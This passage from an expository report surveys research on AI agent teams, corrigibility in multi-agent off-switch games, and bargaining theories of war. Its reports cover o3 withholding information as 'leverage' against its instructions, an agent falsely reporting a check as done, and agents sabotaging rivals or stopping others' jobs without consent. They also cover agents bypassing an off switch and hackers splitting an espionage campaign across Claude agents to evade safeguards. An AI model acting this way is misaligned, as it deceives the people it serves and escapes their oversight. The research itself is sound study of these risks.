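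Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. The gap was not due to a shortage of computing, because each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take more than a single agent, and raising the limit did not improve results. The gap was widest for tasks of medium difficulty.

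In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of that fall may have happened only because more features had to work. If each agent adds one feature, the result for pairs implies a success rate of about 83 per cent per feature, and four features would all work 47 per cent of the time even if the agents never interfered with each other. Coordination problems would then account for the remaining drop, from 47 to 30 per cent.

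The researchers also ran the tasks with messages switched off, and success rates did not change significantly, even though messages reduced the number of clashes when the program merged the code. Pairs that opened with a plan had clashes in 29 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for pairs that did not. Agents used up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but these were mostly about where each agent would work. In one failed run, the two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. An agent's few sentences leave out most of what it has learned about the program and decided about the design, so its partner has to guess the rest.

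The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why pairs failed. In 42 per cent of them, one agent had explained its plan clearly and the other acted as if it had not received the message. One agent, for instance, was told where its partner's code would go and then wrote its own part as though that code would not exist. In another 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise. In one run, an agent promised to insert a check at particular lines and later reported the job done, but the check was missing from the merged program. The other 26 per cent were failures to communicate, as when an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply.

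*CooperBench* offers the hypothesis that agents ignore what their partners tell them because developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot check. This wariness is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but a partner working on a separate copy of the code can offer only such claims. The experiment's design makes the problem worse than it usually is in practice, since human programmers can normally look at each other's code. The successful pairs often avoided the problem by being very specific. They claimed exact ranges of lines for themselves, or one agent laid out two complete plans and the other chose between them.

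Anthropic gave its agents the shared code repository that the *CooperBench* pairs lacked. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The 80-agent teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, merged most of their changes while also working on one another's files.

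So newer models handle this part of teamwork better, but Anthropic's agents still did not make a good game. The games ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste, which would be a lack of competence more than a failure to coordinate. The experiment had no single-agent baseline, so it is unclear whether 80 agents made a better game than one would have.

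### Facts spread over many agents

One reason to use a team is that a task may involve more information than a single agent can take in at once. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams can handle such tasks by dividing the data for each one equally among 2 to 100 agents and requiring every agent to submit the answer for the whole. To find the largest number in a long list, one agent only has to collect the others' results. To compute a running total, each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours, and to sort the list, any agent may need data from any other.

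The study used three models that anyone can download and run. The table shows the percentage success rate of the best one, DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Number of agents | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent collects the results | 85 | 72 | 69 | 66 | 38 | 41 |
| Neighbours exchange data | 62 | 55 | 28 | 30 | 17 | 14 |
| Everyone exchanges data | 36 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Coordination explains only part of the decline, because the amount of data grew with the number of agents and made the tasks harder. To account for this, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a lone agent. On the hardest kind of task, a lone agent using GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the data meant for two agents and 27 per cent with the data meant for fifty, while the corresponding teams succeeded 41 per cent and 0 per cent of the time. These team figures are higher than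 the averages the paper gives elsewhere for the same model. If the lower figures are right, the teams fell even further short of the lone agent. The comparison deliberately does not equalise budgets. The lone agent shows what a team could achieve if its members could exchange information perfectly and without using any of their budget.

The agents were quite good at organising themselves. In the search for the largest number, they sent almost all messages to one agent, the most efficient arrangement, without being told to. They made their mistakes afterwards. Liu and colleagues classified the faults in about 300 runs, some of which had more than one. In 37 per cent, agents submitted an answer too early; one member of a group of 100 answered after contacting only 28 of the others. In 30 per cent, the agents ended up with different answers. In 29 per cent, they had all the data and still calculated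 wrongly. On the hardest tasks, having one agent collect everything made results worse, because the collector could not handle so much data.

Teams can fail to combine even a handful of facts. Psychologists study this in people with "hidden profile" tests, and Anthropic ran a version with groups of four AI agents. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts needed to identify the right one were divided among them. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of 400 discussions, which is worse than choosing at random. As in human groups, the discussion settled on what everybody already knew, and the agent with the crucial fact either did not mention it or gave way. Groups running on Mythos 5,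 one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

Making agents more trusting would be an unsafe way to fix this. In another Anthropic test, an agent made decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Mythos 5 thus did well both at accepting a lone report that was right and at discounting one that was wrong. This suggests that agents can get better at judging whom to believe, although groups of Mythos 5 agents still did much worse than a single agent with all the facts.

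### More voices in one discussion

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, report that performance first rises and then falls as a team grows, as one would expect if a few agents help but many get in each other's way. They put one to eight copies of a model into a shared conversation and gave each copy its own personality and field of expertise. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first copy wrote the answer.

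A long conversation can confuse a model even if the speakers cooperate perfectly, so Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, then answered 61 per cent of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. Accuracy still rose and then fell, so length alone does not seem to explain the pattern. But each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the differences between 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51 could easily be due to chance.

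The pattern is also far from universal. With smaller models, accuracy declined as the team grew. Llama 3.1-70B lost 27 percentage points on algebra between one agent and eight, while its accuracy on philosophy fell and then partly recovered. Li and colleagues claim the inverted U only for teams that at least match a single agent at two different team sizes. This condition excludes cases of steady decline, so part of the finding follows from how they selected the teams.

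Their comparison with a lone agent that reasons step by step is more informative. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the lone agent did far better than the group, even though the computation needed for the group's conversation grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Li and colleagues attribute this to broken chains of thought. Each step of a proof must follow from the one before, and an agent that takes over partway through may misread the argument, repeat it or start a different one, which is the same problem as in Minecraft.

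Kim and colleagues also tested teams of one to nine agents, using two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Together, the two studies suggest that the useful number of agents for conversations of this kind is often below ten, though neither supports a single best number.

### Identical agents make identical mistakes

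Copies of one model in the same situation often do the same thing, as they did in several of Anthropic's experiments. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their first line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Several agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

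Agents that behave alike do more harm when they share a resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Many of them chose to repeat their requests about 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often makes sense for one agent, but it blocks the system if all the agents do it.

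Anthropic also had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and let them talk between rounds. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's total reward. The players have separate payoffs, so the game doesn't test teams with a shared goal, but it does show that agents can fail together without anyone planning it. In a group of people, a few might have kept cooperating a little longer.

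Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different instructions, histories and developers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that deliberately mixing models made a team's answers more varied, but variety helps only if the added members are good enough. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. In debates, the mixed teams scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attributed most of that gain to the stronger members.

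### Where larger teams do well

Large teams do best when the work divides easily and one agent's failure does not spoil the work of the others, as in searching software for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview the same instruction, to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

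The team found about three times as many flaws per token as the agents working alone. But the agents working alone were told to look only in the core parts of each project, and about half of the team's finds were elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core parts, Anthropic judges the two methods about equally efficient. The experiment therefore shows the value of letting agents choose where to look, but is much weaker evidence that talking to one another helped. Still, a large team kept finding flaws at a steady rate. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would have found more than either alone. The team's members also built their own tools and began to specialise. Anthropic predicts that coordinated teams will eventually beat separate agents at this work.

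The quality of the model matters a great deal here. The same kind of team running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. Kim and colleagues' follow-up on web research also suggests that model quality matters, since at least one kind of team beat the lone agent with each of three newer models. Success rose from 45 to 48 per cent with GPT-5.2, from 36 to 50 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34 to 48 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Flash. These figures somewhat overstate the teams' advantage, because they compare the best of four team structures with a single lone agent. The two larger gains are still hard to dismiss, and they are bigger than the average gain that any team structure achieved on the same tasks with the older models.

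Training agents together might also improve their teamwork. These experiments all used existing models, and none trained agents to work as a team. *CooperBench* argues that agents already coordinate well occasionally, by dividing up the work clearly or agreeing on a plan before they start, and that training which rewards joint success could make this common. This is plausible, because ignored messages and broken promises look more like bad habits than fixed limits. Such training would help less with tasks like crafting in Minecraft, where there was hardly any work to divide.

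## What happens when agents act for different people

The teams described so far had a single goal, but agents that meet will often represent different people. Patients' agents may compete for appointments at the same clinic, and researchers' agents for the same computing budget. Three properties of an agent matter here. Its capability is how well it can carry out tasks, its alignment is how faithfully it serves its principal, and its cooperativeness is how able and willing it is to cooperate with the other agents. An agent can be capable and aligned but uncooperative, like a skilled and completely loyal divorce lawyer who helps run up legal fees that consume most of what the couple had to divide.

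### Loyal agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each government in the arms race described earlier hands its decision to a perfectly loyal agent. Arming is still better for each government whatever the other does, so both agents arm, and each government gets −2 instead of the −1 it would get if both disarmed. A government would do even worse if it alone disarmed, but no outcome is worse for the two together. Neither agent has disobeyed or miscalculated, and a more intelligent agent would make the same choice.

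An agent loyal only to its own government would not disarm alone, even if it foresaw this result, because doing so would lower its government's payoff from −2 to −3. If "aligned" instead means caring equally about both sides, an aligned agent would disarm. The sum of the payoffs is higher when it disarms, whether the other side disarms (−2 against −3) or arms (−3 against −4), so two such agents would both disarm.

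But the governments would first have to choose impartial agents. A government that replaces an impartial agent with a loyal one raises its payoff from −1 to 0 if the other side's agent is impartial, and from −3 to −2 if the other side's agent is loyal. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the people choosing the agents now face the same dilemma. A loyal agent with foresight could do better for its government by offering to disarm if the other side does too, but intelligence and loyalty don't give it a way to make that promise binding.

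Agents sometimes give way. The three copies that Anthropic told to rewrite one program in different languages often sabotaged each other, but in several runs with Mythos 5 they agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest, and the losers then abandoned their users' orders. The eventual winner had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favour its own language. Such a settlement might please colleagues at one company but leave rival firms feeling that their agents had let them down.

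### Unable or unwilling

Researchers can isolate the ability to cooperate by removing every conflict of interest. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had 32 models solve small mazes. Two copies of the same model each received a map with about half the squares hidden. Together the maps showed the whole maze, and the copies had to agree on every move. Almost every model did reliably worse with a copy of itself than alone with both maps.

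In one failed attempt, the first agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second used column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which look the same either way, so the mismatch was hard to notice. Small models trained to imitate larger ones seemed to be affected most. Much of the gap closed when a stronger model took the first few turns before handing over to a weaker one, which suggests that a large part of the difficulty is agreeing on terms at the start. Larger models and those that reason at length generally did better, so this weakness may fade.

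*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* examines whether agents are willing to help each other. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for pieces and send them at no cost, and a public list showed which agent had each piece. An agent earned money only from its own tasks, so it neither gained nor lost by helping, but its instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue.

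A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, sending and submitting. Groups running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of that number, those on OpenAI's o3-mini 50 per cent, and those on the more capable o3 17 per cent. General capability did not predict the results across the eight models in the study, though eight are too few to rule out a link.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could do its own part of the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the group reached 15 per cent. In its private reasoning, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it would have lost nothing by sharing it. About 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none of those from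 Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

Inability and unwillingness are harder to tell apart in other models. In the normal version of the game, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests, yet its groups' performance fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum when software made the requests. Reluctance alone does not explain this drop very well, and the automatic requests may have caused some difficulty themselves.

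Small changes to the game greatly increased some models' output. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output, though only to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the procedure (ask, send, submit) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped several models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Withholding information in this game was also a failure of alignment, because the agents had instructions to help the group, which agents with different users do not have.

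### One coordinator against one agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for something scarce. The scenarios belonged to four environments:

- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs (25 scenarios).
- Programmers share the machines that test their changes before a release deadline (3 scenarios).
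- Urgent patients seek appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to make room (24 scenarios).
- Friends or colleagues arrange a joint food order, restaurant reservation or trip (25 scenarios).

In each scenario, the researchers compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table shows how close two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, came to the best achievable result when the agents in a team could message each other.

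| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, one user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the researchers checked whether the final order honoured it. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

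Without messages, teams sharing the token budget achieved almost nothing (7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5). But at the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without messages and 70 per cent with them. When a clinic patient supplied the facts in one call, teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93 per cent of the time and the coordinator 97 per cent. When the same kind of facts came in over several calls, the rates were 57 per cent for the teams and 93 per cent for the coordinator.

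Teams often stalled as they grew. As the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything about the token budget fell from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5. Agents running on OpenAI's models and on Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when its agents behave in ways that users would resent.

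In the group bookings, at least one agent overrode the user's request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about someone that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour caused the poor results. They used Claude models to judge consent and unsupported claims, and did not check those judgements against human ones.

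Agents that share a resource can also overuse it. Anthropic's job queue, for example, received about 20,500 requests for each job it accepted. Economists call such overuse the tragedy of the commons. Suppose ten agents send equally many requests and the system picks requests at random, so each agent gets 10 per cent of the places. If one agent doubles its requests, its share rises to 18 per cent, while the added congestion affects all ten. If they all double their requests, each is back at 10 per cent and the system has twice as many requests to handle. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

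The remedies that worked in *Worse Together* differed by environment. For the token budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator, but teams with sixteen did not. Teams facing the release deadline reached 97 per cent with a lead, a shared order of priority and a decision to drop the least important change. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order of priority alone.

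The agents at the clinic needed clearer instructions. Sonnet 5 agents had often offered patients a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care, and Opus 5 agents had often booked them for a later day, even when they had all the facts showing the case was urgent. The researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71 to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both new rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator had not received these instructions.

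In the group bookings, allowing only a lead agent to place the order made no difference. Nearly every request reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent ordered before a request had entered its working context. When the researchers replayed failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 46 per cent succeeded. When they added a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded.

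Selfishness therefore seems to explain only part of the losses. Opus 5 agents never took over another user's job, yet their teams achieved less than half of what the coordinator did with the token budget. A coordinator sees every request, while a team's agents have different loyalties and different information. Paliskara and colleagues did not test teams of separate agents that all served the same user, so their comparison cannot fully separate the effects of divided loyalties from those of divided information. Their scenarios also left room for reasonable compromises, and agents whose users have more at stake may behave differently.

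### Should one agent serve everyone?

A single agent cannot miss a message from itself, and it is clear who has to set priorities. But it also has to decide whose interests count for how much. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action that maximises

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is the benefit to user i and wᵢ is the weight that user receives, within rules about authority and privacy. Suppose that the last free appointment is worth 10 to one patient and 6 to another. With equal weights, the first patient gets it. If the second patient's weight is twice as large, the comparison is 10 against 12 and the second patient gets it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rightly treats the question of whose interests come first as a matter of governance as well as technology. Whoever sets the weights has power over every user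 at once, and so does anyone who gains control of the agent. A user who expects to lose has good reason to want a separate, loyal agent.

Current models also have difficulty serving several people. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with simulated users. When users' instructions conflicted, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in following the right ones fell from 94 to 87 per cent, and Qwen3.5's fell from 92 to 82 per cent. In another test, the agent had to guard confidential information that only some users were allowed to see. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost none of the information, but scored only 60 out of 100 for helping users who were entitled to it.

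Scheduling a meeting was harder still. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80 per cent of cases, and most models did worse with larger groups. Its success rate was 85 per cent when participants disclosed their full availability and 75 per cent when they disclosed only part of it. Full disclosure therefore helps a shared agent do its job, but it also increases the harm a leak would do.

In the instruction test, the correct answer depended partly on seniority, so a chief executive's order overrode an engineer's. Yang and colleagues warn that using such a ranking in practice could reinforce existing power inequalities. They recommend explicit, auditable rules and a right for users to contest the agent's decisions.

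The remedies in *Worse Together* suggest a compromise in which users keep their own agents but share a lead, an order of priority or a software check. This keeps much of the benefit of coordination without requiring people to entrust everything to one agent. But someone must have authority over the shared resource, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups of agents that form by chance may have no one who does.

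### Safe agents, unsafe group

Developers mostly test safety one agent at a time, but Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of safe agents is often unsafe. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude divide the operation into tasks that looked harmless and then gave them to other Claude agents. Safeguards that examined each task separately did not detect the operation's purpose. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent running on the same model.

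Corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, can also fail to carry over when agents act for different people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) introduced the usual way to analyse it. An agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose it believes that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to that person. Acting is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a person who knows the true value will allow the good action and block the bad one. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

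Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, the agent waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent with a more extreme estimate trusts its own judgement over the person's.

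In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a manager can stop either campaign unless its agent bypasses the off switch. Both agents want the firm to profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 0.4 times the first's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives each agent's expected profit, with the first agent's figure first.

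| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If the second agent waits, the first does better by acting, because 0.41 is more than 0.39. The second then does better by acting too, because 0.10 is more than 0.03. Switching off is never the best choice for either, so both bypass the manager. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign.

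The formula shows how a second agent changes the decision. If the second campaign is certain to run, adding the first changes the firm's profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this change to be 0.38, with a variance of 0.32. The limit is then only 0.16, so the agent acts.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot affect the choice. But corrigibility can fail with even a small departure from this sum. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign alone will expect it to add 0.55, which is above the limit.

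The result shows that testing agents one by one cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but not how often real groups would fail. The example depends on differences as small as 0.02, on agents that can bypass the switch, and on a manager who makes mistakes. The agents also cannot talk, and neither becomes less confident when it learns that the other disagrees.

The advertising agents had a single overseer. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues sketched a case with different principals, in which two nations' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. In their illustrative payoffs, each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should wait if it expects the other to wait, and act if it expects the other to act. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains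 by breaking a promise to wait if the other keeps its promise, so the systems need only a good reason to believe each other.

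## Why agents fight although fighting wastes value

Players in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken choose between two fixed actions. Parties to a real dispute can usually also make each other offers, which ought to make fighting rare. Two companies in a lawsuit know that legal fees will leave them less to share, and two governments know that war will destroy part of what they want.

Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that whatever division a fight produces, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from settling, not just that one side badly wanted the prize or expected to win it. Fearon wrote about states, but his model fits any two parties that can either fight or settle. Whether machines would fight less depends on which of the causes below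 they could remove.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides want a prize worth 1, such as a territory that they can divide at any point. If they fight, the first side wins all of it with probability p; otherwise the second side does. Whoever wins, the first side loses a and the second side loses b from the fighting, in the same units as the prize. Fighting is therefore worth p − a to the first side and 1 − p − b to the second.

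A settlement gives x to the first side and 1 − x to the second. The first side prefers it to war if x is more than p − a. The second prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, or in other words if x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war if x lies between

p − a and p + b

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The first side would win a war with probability p, and fighting would make the first side lose a and the second lose b. Both sides would do better than war under any settlement that gives the first side between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range has width a + b, so it exists whenever fighting wastes any value. If p = 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. War would be worth 0.5 to the first side and 0.3 to the second, while a settlement at 0.6 would give them 0.6 and 0.4.

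An increase in p, the first side's chance of winning, shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war but does not eliminate it. If p rises to 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The second side has to concede more, but it still does better by conceding than by fighting. In this model, strength determines how the prize is divided and does not by itself lead to war. Higher stakes do narrow the range, because a and b measure the costs of fighting relative to the value of the prize. If both sides come to value the prize twice as much, the same casualties count for half as much.

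The derivation assumes that the sides agree on p, that neither likes to gamble, that they can divide the prize, and that each would keep to a settlement. Most explanations of war drop one of these assumptions.

### Private information

Each side usually knows things about its own strength, or its willingness to fight, that the other cannot verify. Suppose the first side faces an opponent that is either weak, so that p = 0.7, or strong, so that p = 0.4. War again takes 0.1 from each side. The first side makes one final demand, and the opponent either accepts it or fights.

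A weak opponent will concede up to 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and a strong one up to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Only two demands are therefore worth considering:

- If the first side demands 0.5, either kind of opponent accepts, and the first side gets 0.5.
- If it demands 0.8, a weak opponent accepts. A strong one fights, which leaves the first side with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If w is the probability that the opponent is weak, the higher demand is worth 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w), which equals 0.3 + 0.5w. This is more than 0.5 when w is above 0.4. At even odds the higher demand is worth 0.55, so the first side makes it, and war comes half the time. The first side has made no mistake, because the gamble is worth taking given what it knows. As in chicken, players are more cautious when a clash would do more damage. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, the higher demand would be the better choice only when w was above 0.57, and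 at even odds there would be peace.

The opponent cannot prevent the war by saying that it is strong, because a weak opponent would say the same thing to keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.2. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, statements that have no direct effect on payoffs change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the first side does not pick its demand at random. Private information therefore leads to war only when a side also has a reason to misrepresent it.

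An opponent can make its claim to be strong more believable by taking a step that would lose a weak side more than it gained, such as mobilising an army. In the example, a weak opponent gains 0.3 by passing for strong, so the step would have to lose it more than that. Even then, a strong opponent has no reason to give up value to prove its strength, because it ends up with 0.5 whether it convinces the first side or fights. It would do so only if it expected to keep some of what peace saves. Fearon adds that the most convincing signals often create a real risk of war, so signalling can increase the danger it is supposed to remove.

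Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and in 1903 they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far recent reforms had improved their own army, but they had no good way to share this knowledge. The Russians would not have believed a mere statement, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had.

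### Commitment problems

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one cannot be trusted to keep a settlement. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such cases.

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes. The declining side would win a war now with probability 0.7 but a war next year with probability only 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. In each year of peace, the rising side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, as in Fearon's version of the model.

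War now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining side. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rising side will leave it no more than 0.2 of next year's prize. This year, the rising side can offer at most the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. The declining side can therefore rely on at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from peace, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from war, so it attacks.

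War gives the declining side 1.3 and the rising side 0.5, a total of 1.8, while peace would leave 2 to divide. Both would do better if the declining side received all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's, which would give them 1.4 and 0.6. The rising side would gladly promise this to avoid a war, but the declining side knows that next year its rival could get away with leaving it only 0.2, for a total of 1.2, which is less than it gets from war. As Fearon points out, the declining side may fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

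Whether the declining side attacks depends on how fast power shifts and on who sets the terms. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace would be worth 1.4 to it and it would not attack. In the original example, it would also not attack if it could set next year's terms, because the rising side would accept 0.6 rather than fight. That would leave 0.4 for the declining side and make peace worth 1.4 to it.

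According to Powell, war comes no matter who sets the terms if the amount that the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than peace would save. In the example, that amount grows by 0.1, from 0.5 this year to 0.6 next year, while peace saves 0.2. If the declining side's chance of winning fell to 0.1 instead of 0.3, the amount would grow by 0.3, and no way of bargaining would prevent the war.

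Germany in 1914 is Fearon's main case. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, which would let Russia press Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, much harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but nobody could have enforced the promise once its army had grown. Fearon does not think this problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's action against Serbia. But fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, and private information increased the risk because they dismissed Russia's warnings as bluster.

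An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem without any long-term decline. Suppose the first side wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if its opponent does. It will attack rather than accept a peace that gives it less than 0.65, and its opponent will attack rather than accept one that gives the first side more than 0.55. No settlement satisfies both, although both would prefer many settlements to war. Powell treats this as another rapid shift in power, since a side that keeps talking instead of striking gives the other the advantage. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since Europe's leaders had lived at peace for years with the weapons they had in July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements that can last, which leaves less room for misjudgement.

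The prize can also be a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, in large part because its leaders did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's that limits this argument. If each small piece of territory changes the balance of power only slightly, the threatened side gives ground a little at a time and the two never fight. In this model, war occurs only if a concession would change the balance suddenly, as when a country gives up a mountain pass or river on which its defence depends.

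Powell adds a commitment problem that can arise even when power does not shift. Staying at peace can be expensive if both sides have to keep arming. Suppose weapons take up 20 per cent of their combined income every year, and a war would permanently destroy 10 per cent of it but let the winner disarm. If both sides care enough about the future, at least one of them does better by fighting. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an enforceable agreement to disarm would be better still. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to think about starting a war at the best available moment.

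### Prizes that cannot be divided

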